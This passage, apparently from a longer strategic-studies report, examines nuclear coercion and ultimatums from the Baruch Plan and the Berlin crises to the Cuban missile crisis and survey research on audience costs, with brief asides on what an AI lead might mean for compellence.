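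Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists it among seven proposals for international control made between July 1944 and June 1946. Under the plan, only an international authority could do research on atomic explosives, and inspectors would look for violations. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. According to EBSCO's *International Control of Atomic Energy*, the two sides also disagreed about when the United States should give up its bombs. The United States would do so after the controls were working, while Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet counterproposal kept the veto and required the bombs to be destroyed within three months of ratification.

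On 30 December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to adopt its report, which included Baruch's ban on the veto. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). The plan still needed Soviet agreement in the Security Council and never got it.

The plan called for the Soviet Union to stop a project it was already pursuing as fast as it could, which made it a compellent demand in substance. But it had no deadline, and Washington never said what would happen if Moscow refused. It also offered very weak assurance. Moscow would have had to stop its programme and open its laboratories while only the United States had bombs and knew how to make them. If Washington then kept its bombs or made further demands, Moscow would have had no way to respond. Few demands could raise *f* as much as asking a state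 to give up the weapon that would protect it from later demands.

A better plan than the Baruch Plan might also have failed. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Holloway doubts that telling Stalin about the bomb before Hiroshima would have changed his mind, since he would have wanted one anyway. Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger and a Soviet bomb as the obvious remedy. He told his chief scientist to ask for whatever he liked. By 1950, the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the project.

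### Iran and the other Soviet retreats

Iran is the best candidate for a case in which the monopoly helped compel the Soviet Union. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war and stayed after 2 March 1946, the date by which Moscow had agreed to withdraw them. Iran took the matter to the new United Nations with American support, and the troops had left by May. Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum. Historians have found no trace of one in the State Department's files, and a White House spokesman backed away from the claim soon after Truman made it.

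Moscow had other reasons to leave. The dispute was embarrassing it at the United Nations, and the Iranian government had promised it an oil agreement, so Stalin could tell himself he was getting something in return for withdrawing. When Iran later backed out of the agreement, the Soviet Union did not send its troops back in, which suggests that northern Iran mattered much less to Stalin than Romania did. The American monopoly may have made him more cautious, but there is no good evidence that anyone made a nuclear threat over Iran, so the case doesn't show that such a threat can force an army to leave.

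The Soviet Union gave way in several other places. In August 1945, Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in Japan, and when Truman refused, the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to approach Hokkaido. Moscow asked for a trusteeship over Tripolitania, in what is now Libya, and did not get it. In August 1946, it demanded a revision of the treaty governing the Turkish Straits and moved some forces into the region, but it dropped the demand after Turkey refused with American and British backing. In all three cases, Stalin gave up something he did not yet have, but he did not give way where his army had already put a friendly government in power. This pattern roughly fits the distinction between deterrence and compellence, although the bomb was only one of several reasons for Soviet caution.

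### The Berlin blockade

In 1948, the Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, made a demand of the Western powers. The United States, Britain and France were preparing to turn their occupation zones in Germany into a West German state, and on 18 June they announced a new currency for those zones. The next day, Soviet forces stopped road traffic to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone, and by 24 June they had also cut the railways and waterways. Stalin wanted the Western powers either to drop their plans for Germany or to leave Berlin.

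Avey finds the timing of the blockade puzzling, because Moscow could have waited about a year and had a bomb of its own. He argues that Stalin thought Germany could not wait, because a revived West Germany tied to the United States seemed to threaten everything the Soviet Union had won in the war. Molotov said on the eve of the blockade that losing in Germany would mean having lost the war itself. Washington clearly saw Stalin as the challenger, but he believed he was defending what he already had, and he was determined enough to take the risks of a challenger.

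The blockade was a clever form of pressure because Soviet troops only had to stand across the roads, and the Western powers would have to start shooting to get through. The airlift reversed this, since Stalin could stop the aircraft only by attacking them. Officials on both sides doubted at first that aircraft could feed and heat a city of over two million people, but by the time the operation ended in September 1949, it had delivered about 2.3 million tons of supplies.

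Stalin could have made the Berlin airlift much harder. Jamming the radars would have badly disrupted it without a shot being fired, but Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed the air routes. Soviet forces also never fully sealed off the city's western sectors. In October 1948, American intelligence reported that trade with the East still met most of the needs of people and industry in those sectors.

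The American nuclear signal was weak. On 15 July, Washington announced that it would send sixty B-29s to Britain, within range of Soviet targets. None of the planes it sent could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviet leaders probably knew it. They already assumed that a war would be nuclear, so they learned nothing new from the bombers. The Politburo had already approved new air defences, mainly around Moscow, on 30 June.

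In May 1949, Stalin lifted the blockade in return for a meeting of foreign ministers about Germany. The meeting confirmed Western access to Berlin and did not stop the creation of West Germany. The threat of nuclear war probably helped keep him from shooting down the transports, which would count as a success for deterrence. Avey admits, however, that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin. Stalin gave up the blockade because it had stopped working. American officials nevertheless came to believe that their atomic diplomacy had worked and could work again. When Nikita Khrushchev renewed the pressure on Berlin ten years later, the Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons.

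### Preventive war and the end of the monopoly

American officials expected the monopoly to end but disagreed about when. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen American wartime science, correctly expected the lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* describes American intelligence on the Soviet programme as a failure at every stage, from collecting information to passing it on.

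A country that will soon lose an advantage has a reason to use it. In January 1946, Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would respond to any untrusted country that began to make atomic weapons by destroying its capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war so that it would accept international control. His proposal would have added a penalty for refusing, which the Baruch Plan lacked. Some American officers also favoured striking before the Soviet Union could strike back.

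The government rejected preventive war for moral and practical reasons. NSC 68, the policy review that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, said that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. It also said that the attack would probably fail, because atomic bombing alone would probably not make Moscow surrender, and the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia. In a broadcast that September, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

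The timing also worked against a strike, which could have preserved the monopoly only before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. For most of that period, the United States had too few bombs to be confident of stopping the Soviet programme, and it did not have hundreds until after the test. The belief that the monopoly would last for many years also made the question of whether to strike seem less urgent than it was.

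The prospect of a Soviet bomb gave Moscow a reason to hold out. Holloway describes the Soviet aim as breaking the monopoly and, until then, denying the Americans any political benefit from it. A concession made in 1946 might last for decades, even though the pressure that produced it might be gone in a few years. But the test of August 1949 did not make Stalin feel safe, and he kept it secret. The test alarmed the United States well before the Soviet Union had an arsenal that could deter anyone.

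### Too hard to use, or hardly used?

There are two explanations for why the monopoly gained the United States so little. One is that compellence is hard even against a state that cannot retaliate in kind. Fear of the bomb made Soviet leaders careful about starting a war, but it also made them less willing to be seen giving way. The other is that the United States barely tried. It had few bombs, could not deliver them well, and never backed a specific demand with a clear nuclear threat and a deadline. On this view, the four years are weak evidence of what a determined government with a large arsenal could have forced.

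The second explanation seems right that nobody tested an open ultimatum, but it is less persuasive as a reason to expect that one would have worked. Washington held back partly because it would have lost Western Europe in a war, and that danger would have remained until the stockpile was large enough to stop the Soviet army quickly. More bombs would not have changed Stalin's stake in Eastern Europe. He became more confrontational between 1946 and 1948, while the stockpile grew more than fivefold, although this had more to do with Germany than with the bomb.

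If compellence itself was the problem, a larger technological lead might deter a rival from seizing more but would do little to make it hand over what it has, and open pressure could make it more stubborn and speed up its efforts to catch up. If the problem was that the United States had too few usable atomic forces, a state that turned its lead into usable forces quickly, as some people hope AI would allow, might do better than Truman did. But it would also need a way to counter the rival's response. In 1948, the risk of losing Western Europe to a Soviet army with no atomic bombs was enough to make Washington cautious. A rival with a survivable nuclear arsenal could also destroy American cities.

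## Berlin, 1958 to 1961: a deadline that lapsed

On 27 November 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to take their troops out of West Berlin. Both sides now had nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev claimed to be ahead in the missiles that could carry them. The Western powers stayed, and nothing happened when the six months ran out. In June 1961, Khrushchev repeated the demand, with a new deadline at the end of the year, but he dropped that deadline in October. By then, East Germany had built the Berlin Wall.

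### Half a year to leave

Khrushchev called West Berlin a bone in his throat. By the autumn of 1958, some ten thousand East Germans were fleeing to it every month, according to *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (George and Smoke, 1974). NATO had also decided in December 1957 to station missiles with American nuclear warheads in Europe, including in West Germany, where they would be within range of the Soviet Union.

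The Soviet Foreign Ministry set out the demand in *The Berlin Ultimatum (November 27, 1958)*, which begins with a long complaint about Western conduct in Germany. The Soviet Union then declared the wartime agreements on Berlin null and void and proposed to make West Berlin a "free city" with its own government and no troops. It would leave Western military traffic alone for half a year. If there was no "adequate agreement" by then, it would give East Germany control of the land, water and air routes. To supply their garrisons, the Western powers would then have to ask permission from a government they did not recognise or force their way through.

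George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, give an ultimatum three parts: a specific demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment. Khrushchev's note had all three. Moscow also offered some assurance, promising to respect West Berlin's capitalist way of life and to place orders with its factories. But in the same document, the Soviet Foreign Ministry wrote that the "most correct and natural" solution would be to reunite Berlin inside East Germany. Moscow had practically announced its next demand, and little would have stopped it from making that demand once the Western troops had gone.

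### The lead that Khrushchev claimed

The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and in October used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For the next four years, Khrushchev publicly claimed that the strategic balance had shifted sharply in his favour.

George and Smoke reconstruct the argument he built on this. East Germany could close the roads to Berlin whenever Moscow let it. If the West tried to reopen them, the much larger Soviet forces nearby would defeat it. The West would then have to accept the loss or use nuclear weapons, and it could not win a nuclear war because it no longer had superiority. It therefore had no reason to fight, and the free city proposal gave it a face-saving way to back down.

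The argument assumes that a government will run a risk only in proportion to its chance of winning. In the theory of brinkmanship, however, a government that cares enough about a city can expose both sides to the danger of a war it does not expect to win. A missile lead would have freed Khrushchev from that danger only if it protected Soviet cities from American retaliation.

In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) warned of a missile gap that would be most dangerous from 1960 to 1964. He granted that the United States would still have enough weapons to annihilate the Soviet Union, but he worried about whether the United States could use them successfully, since it would not strike first.

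Khrushchev's nuclear arsenal was far weaker than he claimed. In 1959, he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that if the West sent tanks to Berlin they would burn, and "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling remarked that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles at the time that could reach Washington. According to the AlliiertenMuseum's *The Second Berlin Crisis 1958 to 1962*, the Soviet arsenal was only partly operational, but news and pictures of Soviet atomic tests still had a strong effect in Western capitals.

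Western governments listened to Khrushchev's claim but did not give him Berlin. George and Smoke find that the NATO allies partly believed the Soviet Union had at least caught up in strategic weapons, but mostly rejected his account of how a fight over Berlin would end. George and Smoke think he failed mainly because he never persuaded Western leaders that he cared more about the city than they did. Berlin is not a clean test, because the allies also kept more confidence in their own forces than he had hoped. Still, even governments that half believed in the Soviet lead did not think it obliged them to leave.

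### How the six months ran out

Schelling warned that a deadline can be too short or too long, and six months in Berlin was arguably both. It was short because three governments would have had to agree to end an occupation, persuade West Germany to go along, and negotiate guarantees for more than two million people. It was also long enough that nobody felt they had to begin. The State Department was relieved when the note arrived, because Moscow had written instead of blocking a road and had apparently put off doing anything until May.

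The West could also appear to meet the demand by talking, since people can argue for years about whether an agreement is "adequate", unlike whether troops have left a city. Another passage of the note seemed to require only that talks start by the deadline. Khrushchev encouraged this reading in private two days later, and his deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, did so publicly in January.

The West made good use of the opening. The State Department's *Note from the United States to the Soviet Union* (1958), dated 31 December, rejected the Soviet arguments, reaffirmed US support for West Berlin and made clear that Washington would negotiate. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had already said he could accept East German officials at the checkpoints as "agents" of the Soviet Union. He later put together a package of minor concessions, which Moscow declined, apparently because it expected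 a better offer. The two sides then agreed to hold a meeting of foreign ministers in May and a summit the following year. The deadline passed on 27 May 1959 with, in George and Smoke's words, "hardly a ripple".

The target of an ultimatum can stall by negotiating, because a coercer that refuses to talk looks as if it wants a war. George and Simons count such stalling among four risks of issuing an ultimatum. The target may think the threat is a bluff, refuse because giving in would be too humiliating, start the war itself, or give a partial or equivocal answer that weakens the threat. The West did roughly the last of these. Washington had a similar difficulty in 2025, when it set deadlines for Moscow over Ukraine.

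Delay helps a target most when it expects the coercer's advantage to fade, so whether a rival expected an AI lead to shrink or grow would matter a good deal. In 1958, anyone who agreed with Kennedy about the missile gap had reason to think the Soviet position was about to improve and the West would get worse terms by waiting, but delay in fact favored the United States.

### Why Khrushchev left himself a way out

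The note's vagueness helped Khrushchev. George and Smoke explain that Soviet doctrine accepted even high risks if Moscow could reduce them by itself at any time. A deadline six months away gave him time to see how the West would react, and he could count almost anything the West did in the meantime as "negotiations" if he wanted to stop.

Khrushchev may also have expected a threatened blockade to work better than a real one. The blockade of 1948 had united the Western allies, but a vague threat might divide them, with each government judging the danger for itself and the least resolute one setting the policy. The threat did partly divide them. *The Deadline Crisis* (Gearson 1998) describes how Britain kept stressing that the West was powerless to stop Khrushchev, which damaged its relations with West Germany. But Khrushchev had made the threat easier to withdraw, which also made it easier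 to ignore.

He also had to decide what to do when the date came. Schelling borrowed a legal term, the "last clear chance", for the position of the only side that can still prevent a crash, like a driver who finds a car parked across his path. A deadline puts the coercer in that position when it expires, because the target can sit still while the coercer has to decide whether to start something dangerous.

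If Khrushchev had carried out his threat to hand the checkpoints to East Germany, East German guards would have blocked the roads and the West would have had to choose whether to shoot. But he would also have lost some control over the risk, because a clash between the guards and a Western convoy could have escalated before Moscow had any say. That seems a good reason for a government that preferred controllable risks to keep finding grounds for delay.

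Each lapse also makes the next deadline less believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the West thought in 1958 that there was a 50 percent chance Khrushchev was serious. Suppose also that he would act on the day with a probability of 80 percent if he was serious, and never if he was bluffing. The chance of action is then 40 percent. If the day passes quietly, the chance that he is serious falls to about 17 percent, and the chance that he will act on a second deadline falls to about 13 percent. If the second deadline also lapses, the chance that he will act on a third is about 3 percent. This assumes nothing else has changed. A new government, a stronger arsenal or a more urgent grievance can make an old threat believable again, and by 1961 the Americans had a new president.

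Deadlines often work elsewhere. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) describes a dataset of 87 ultimatums from 1920 to 2020 in *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, which introduces a book by HCSS's Tim Sweijs. The targets complied with almost half of them, whereas Downes found that compellence in general succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Even when the crisis escalated, the coercer got what it had demanded more often than not. But governments will tend to issue ultimatums when they expect them to succeed. Apart from the Berlin crises, HCSS's examples include Japanese ultimatums to China in the 1930s, American ones to Iraq and a Saudi-led one to Qatar, and none of those targets had nuclear weapons. Sweijs divides ultimatums into dictates, conditional declarations of war, bluffs and exercises in brinkmanship. Khrushchev's was either a bluff or brinkmanship,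 depending on whether he ever meant to carry it out.

### Troops that only had to stay

The Western garrisons in the same city had a much easier task. They could not have held West Berlin against a Soviet attack, and in purely military terms the city was a liability to NATO. But they were just large enough that the Soviet Union could not take it quickly without an open, large-scale assault. Planners later called this a trip-wire. An assault might have brought a NATO advance from West Germany, and Moscow would then have had to back down in public or fight a major war in Europe.

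The Western garrisons had no deadline to meet, because they kept the West's promise by being in Berlin. If the Soviet Union did nothing for another ten years, the West had what it wanted, while Khrushchev lost a little credibility with each month of inaction. Berlin had little military use, but Western leaders had a large stake in it because they had come to see it as a test of the whole alliance. They expected a withdrawal under pressure to demoralise NATO and cause a political crisis in West Germany.

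The trip-wire did not protect the West from threats. George and Smoke say that Moscow "designed around" American deterrence. Western plans concentrated on a blockade or an attack, and Khrushchev had found a milder form of pressure. On 14 November 1958, two weeks before the note, Soviet personnel held three American army trucks outside Berlin for eight and a half hours. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, wanted to send a test convoy and rescue it with minimum force if necessary. President Eisenhower instead suspended all convoys while he consulted the allies, but he let them resume before the note arrived. Even troops who only have to remain in place need supplies, and a rival can interfere with those supplies without attacking anyone.

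### A second deadline and the end of the missile gap

The planned summit collapsed in May 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Khrushchev then waited for the next president, John F. Kennedy, and met him in Vienna in June 1961.

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Khrushchev offered to let Western troops stay in Berlin and use the access routes freely for six months. Kennedy asked if they would then have to leave, and Khrushchev said yes. If the United States refused, Khrushchev said, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany in December that would end Western rights in Berlin, and he called this decision "firm and irrevocable". As a way to save face, he suggested that token contingents of Western and Soviet troops might remain in West Berlin under an agreement registered with the United Nations.

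Much of the talk was about which side would have the last clear chance to avoid war. Kennedy said Khrushchev was the one who wanted to force a change. Khrushchev replied that a peace treaty would not move any borders and that the United States would decide whether there was war or peace.

The deadline sounded firm in private but soon became unclear in public. Papers Past's *No Deadline On Berlin By Russia*, a press report from 9 June 1961, cites an unnamed source who claimed that Khrushchev had "imposed no cut-off date" in Vienna. Kennedy still took the threat seriously and reinforced the American garrison, so the lapse of the earlier deadline in 1959 had not made the new one harmless.

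He also knew by then that the missile gap did not exist. Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy secretary of defence, told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that the Pentagon had concluded by February or March 1961 that America was ahead in missiles. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, inadvertently disclosed this at an informal press briefing. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reports that the White House was embarrassed and that a Republican newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign".

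The administration made its full public correction on 21 October 1961, in a speech by Gilpatric that the State Department and Kennedy had approved. He said the United States need not accept "Kremlin boasts" at face value, and that its retaliatory force was so powerful that any Soviet move triggering it would be "an act of self-destruction", as quoted in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed*. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, he recalled that the speech was partly meant to answer Soviet pressure over access to Berlin.

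Khrushchev told the Soviet party congress on 17 October that he would not insist on signing the treaty by the end of the year. Gilpatric spoke four days later, so his speech cannot have caused that retreat. Khrushchev had always known how few missiles he had. He learned from the speech only that the Americans knew it too and were willing to say so, which would make it harder to bluff about their number again. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied on 23 October by boasting about the size of Soviet warheads instead. The crisis was still dangerous after the deadline had gone. A few days after Malinovsky's reply, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in Berlin, in a dispute over the movement of Allied personnel.

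### What the Wall gave Khrushchev

A better explanation for the retreat is that Khrushchev had already dealt with his most urgent problem, the flight of East Germans to the West. On 13 August 1961, East Germany closed the border around West Berlin and began to build the Wall. It stood on East German ground and needed no Western consent. Khrushchev had moved from coercion to something much closer to brute force, directed at East Germans who wanted to leave. The West would have had to attack the Wall to remove it, so this time the West had the last clear chance to avoid a clash. Western governments kept their troops in West Berlin and left the Wall standing.

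Khrushchev twice failed to compel the West to leave, if that was his aim. He also failed to detach West Germany from its allies, the larger aim that George and Smoke attribute to Moscow. But he largely succeeded if he wanted to save East Germany, and his threats may have helped. Western governments had spent nearly three years worrying about their own access to the city, which probably made them readier to tolerate a wall that didn't interfere with that access.

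The threats deserve little of the credit, though, because the Soviet Union could have closed the border at any time. Khrushchev seems to have turned to the Wall because three years of ultimatums had failed to make the West accept a solution he preferred. E-International Relations' *Why did the Soviets provoke a series of crises over Berlin* reports the view of the historians Hope Harrison and W. R. Smyser that the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, used the exodus to push Moscow into closing the border. It adds that Khrushchev had not wanted a wall. He had reason not to, since a state that has to wall its people in shows everyone that it has failed.

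## Cuba, 1962: a demand met with a secret concession

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy had publicly warned Khrushchev in September not to put such missiles there, but Khrushchev was already sending them in secret. Deterrence had failed, and Kennedy had to get the missiles out. He demanded their removal on 22 October, and six days later Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would comply. For the next quarter of a century, most people believed that Kennedy had given almost nothing in return.

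### From the quarantine to the deal

In his speech of 22 October, Kennedy made a deterrent threat as well as the demand. He said the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack "requiring a full retaliatory response". Schelling noted that this did not fit well with the administration's policy of keeping its response in proportion to the attack, but he thought the statement itself made all-out war more likely if a missile was launched.

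Khrushchev could obey that threat and still leave the missiles in Cuba. To pressure him, Kennedy ordered a naval "quarantine", a blockade of weapons shipments under a less warlike name. Soviet captains had to decide whether to run it, and most ships carrying weapons turned back. But the navy could stop only new deliveries, and Soviet crews kept preparing the missiles that had already arrived.

Khrushchev then made two different offers. In a private letter of 26 October, he vaguely proposed to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day, he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles, which were stationed in Turkey under a NATO decision. According to the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, Kennedy's advisers were at first unsure which offer to treat as the real one.

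That evening, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1962) reported the conversation to Moscow in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. Kennedy said that his government was determined to get rid of the bases and would bomb them "in the extreme case". He expected the Soviet Union to retaliate somewhere in Europe, starting a war that would kill millions of Americans and Russians. If Moscow stopped work on the bases and made the missiles unusable under international supervision, the United States would lift the quarantine and promise not to invade. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that the president saw no great difficulty in removing the Jupiters but could say nothing about it in public, and that the removal would take four or five months.

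Khrushchev accepted the next day. The world heard about the promise not to invade and nothing about Turkey.

### Why Khrushchev could agree

It was easier to tell whether a demand had been met in Cuba than in Berlin, where the two sides could have argued for years about whether an agreement was "adequate". American aircraft could photograph the Cuban launch sites to see whether the missiles were still there. Because Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, refused to let inspectors into the country, the Americans relied on checks from the air and on looking at the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

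Khrushchev could also comply quickly, because he needed no other government's consent to have his troops dismantle the missiles, whereas the Western powers would have had to negotiate the future of Berlin. Khrushchev lost a cheap way of bringing more American cities within range, but he kept every missile and bomber on Soviet soil and so gave up nothing that protected the Soviet Union at home. Stalin would have had to give up much more under the Baruch Plan. So would a rival facing a threat to its nuclear forces at home, such as the one Moscow hinted at against China in 1969.

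Robert Kennedy's message had all three parts of an ultimatum: a specific demand, a deadline of the next day and the threat of an air strike. But he told Dobrynin that the deadline was "a request, and not an ultimatum", and Dobrynin replied that the Soviet Union would never accept an ultimatum. Calling it a request let Moscow comply without admitting that it had obeyed an ultimatum. The short deadline was also practical because Khrushchev only had to agree in principle by then.

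The public promise not to invade probably did the most to save Khrushchev's face. He could say that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba and that Cuba was now safe. The removal of the Jupiters could not help him save face because he had agreed not to mention it.

### Warheads, local forces or stakes

Three American advantages might explain why Khrushchev gave way, and Kennedy had all of them at once.

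The United States had many times as many nuclear warheads able to reach the Soviet Union as the Soviets had able to reach the United States. Khrushchev had known since Gilpatric's speech a year earlier that Washington knew this. He evidently took the gap seriously, because he sent the missiles to Cuba partly to narrow it. But while American superiority may have frightened Khrushchev, it did not make President Kennedy willing to fight. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that both countries would suffer terribly in a nuclear war, and his brother gave up the Jupiters to reduce the danger.

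Local conventional forces gave Kennedy more usable pressure. Cuba is about 90 miles from Florida, and the United States could blockade it, bomb it or invade it. The Soviet navy could not have protected ships there, so Khrushchev would have had to escalate elsewhere. Berlin counts against this as a full explanation, because the Soviet Union had a similar advantage there and still failed to get the Western garrisons out. Robert Kennedy's remark about retaliation in Europe shows that Washington worried about Soviet local superiority there even while using its own around Cuba.

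The third explanation, which also fits Berlin, is that Kennedy cared more about removing the missiles than Khrushchev did about keeping them. Some evidence for this predates the outcome. Kennedy had publicly committed himself in September, while the Soviet Union had managed without missiles in Cuba until that year. Khrushchev may well have cared more about Castro's survival than about the missiles, and the promise not to invade let him give up the missiles without abandoning Castro.

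The balance of stakes therefore seems to best explain why Khrushchev gave way, and local forces seem to explain how Kennedy could press him without starting a nuclear war. But the comparison with Berlin can't rule out nuclear superiority as an explanation, because the United States had it in both crises and got its main aim in both.

### What neither leader controlled

On 27 October, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 without an order from Moscow. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the American military wanted permission to shoot back, and that doing so would start a chain reaction "very hard to stop". He added that some of the generals were "itching for a fight". This was partly bargaining, since it gave Khrushchev a reason to hurry, but the president had not ordered the incident and could not be sure of preventing another.

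The US Navy was meanwhile using depth charges as signals to force Soviet submarines to the surface. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that President Kennedy covered his mouth with his hand when he heard about this, and that those minutes were the president's "time of greatest worry". The Americans didn't know that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

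Washington also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, these would almost certainly have wiped out the invading American troops. A Soviet general disclosed the weapons at a 1992 conference in Havana, where McNamara had to hold on to a table to steady himself. Kennedy could not have correctly estimated the risk of invading without knowing about them.

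### The price of backing down in public

The idea of an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for publicly backing down, helps explain why the Kennedys insisted on secrecy about Turkey. The American political scientist James Fearon modeled it in 1994. In his model, two governments confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or hold on. The longer they hold on, the more damaging it is to back down. A bluffing government therefore has a reason to quit early, and one that holds on is probably serious. If the damage from backing down would exceed the expected harm from war, a government will prefer to fight. Fearon expected the side with the stronger domestic audience to be less likely to back down, which seemed to give democracies an advantage.

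Between nuclear powers, the effect is more limited. Hardly any political embarrassment could make a government prefer certain nuclear war. In the earlier example with equal stakes and no loss aversion, the challenger's limit rises from 0.99 to 1.98 percent if breaking a public commitment would harm it by as much as the disputed thing is worth. But if the holder makes an equally public commitment, its limit rises from 1 to 2 percent. Neither side gains much advantage, and both are willing to run twice the risk.

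Political scientists have used surveys to test whether the public punishes empty threats. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, described to Americans a foreign crisis in which one country invades its neighbour. Some respondents read that the president stayed out. Others read that he threatened to intervene and then did nothing, or that he went further before backing down. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after an empty verbal threat than when the president stayed out from the start. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated four well-known experiments, including work on audience costs, in seven democracies and found mostly similar results.

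In the preprint *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (2018), Li and Dingding Chen used the same design on 3,261 Chinese adults in 2014. The table shows how much disapproval rose, in percentage points, compared with staying out.

| What the government did before backing down | United States, Tomz | China, Li |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 16 | 12 |
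| Displayed force | 16 | 7.5 |
| Used force without casualties | 23 | 6.8 |
| Used force and took casualties | 32 | 13 |

Chinese respondents disapproved of empty threats almost as much as Americans did, but their disapproval did not rise steadily as the government went further. Some may have given the government credit for a show of strength. Empty threats raised disapproval by 6.3 points among Communist Party members and by 11 points among other respondents, which fits poorly with the theory that insiders in one-party states hold their leaders to their word.

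A third survey, of 2,114 people in 2015, used a more realistic case in which China promised to join a United Nations peacekeeping mission and then stayed away or pulled out early. Disapproval rose by 8.7 points. About three in five of those who disapproved and gave a usable reason mentioned China's international reputation. The samples came from the internet and leaned towards younger, urban and better-educated people, so the exact figures may not hold for China as a whole.

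### How Chinese leaders could justify restraint

A Chinese government can do a good deal to reduce public disapproval of a concession, but foreign threats can increase it. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which their leader made concessions. Approval rose when the leader justified the concessions by promising economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's peaceful identity, pointing to the costs of war for its development, or accepting United Nations mediation. Approval fell below the starting level, especially among nationalists, when he backed down in the face of American military threats. An American government that used a lead in AI to demand an open Chinese retreat could easily provoke the same reaction.

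The wording of the original threat also matters. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats that were not carried out. They also responded well to the argument that restraint now would bring success later. A government that makes threats without naming an action or a date can apparently back down and still please its public.

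A leader may also face trouble if the other side claims victory. In an experiment during the US–China trade war, described in the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai Quek*, Quek and John Koo found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting it as a win. But the United States could undo this effect by claiming a win itself, even if the United States was the one backing down. In another study, of a dispute between China and Japan, Quek and two colleagues found that excuses that helped a Japanese leader at home generally did not repair the damage to Japan's reputation abroad.

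Sometimes a government wants to make retreat harder. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that allowing anti-foreign protests can signal resolve, because such protests are risky and damaging to suppress. But the signal can also harden the other side. Indo-Pacific experts surveyed for *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* thought China more likely to use force and less likely to back down after it had stirred up public opinion, but their policy preferences generally moved against Beijing's interests.

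### Leaders who prefer to keep their hands free

Evidence that the public dislikes empty threats does not show that leaders use this dislike to make their threats believable. Li lists the political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard and the historian Marc Trachtenberg among the sceptics. They object that leaders in real crises seldom tie their hands this way, preferring vague threats that leave room for retreat, and that the public often cares more about the result than about consistency. Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided them.

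Defenders of the theory can reply that a leader who expects a heavy punishment will avoid empty threats, so historians will rarely see the punishment. Survey experiments get around this problem, but their respondents read a short account in which the leader plainly breaks his word, usually without the excuses and changes of subject he would offer in a real crisis. The Chinese studies suggest that such excuses can make a large difference.

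Cuba mostly supports the sceptics. Kennedy had limited his own options in September, but probably because he expected Khrushchev not to send missiles. Once the crisis began, he left himself room to manoeuvre. He chose a quarantine over an air strike, did not retaliate for the lost U-2, and let his brother deny that there was an ultimatum. Yet he clearly believed that the public would punish an open concession. That political risk was real enough to shape the deal, even though neither leader relied on it much as a signal.

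### How secrecy made the concession affordable

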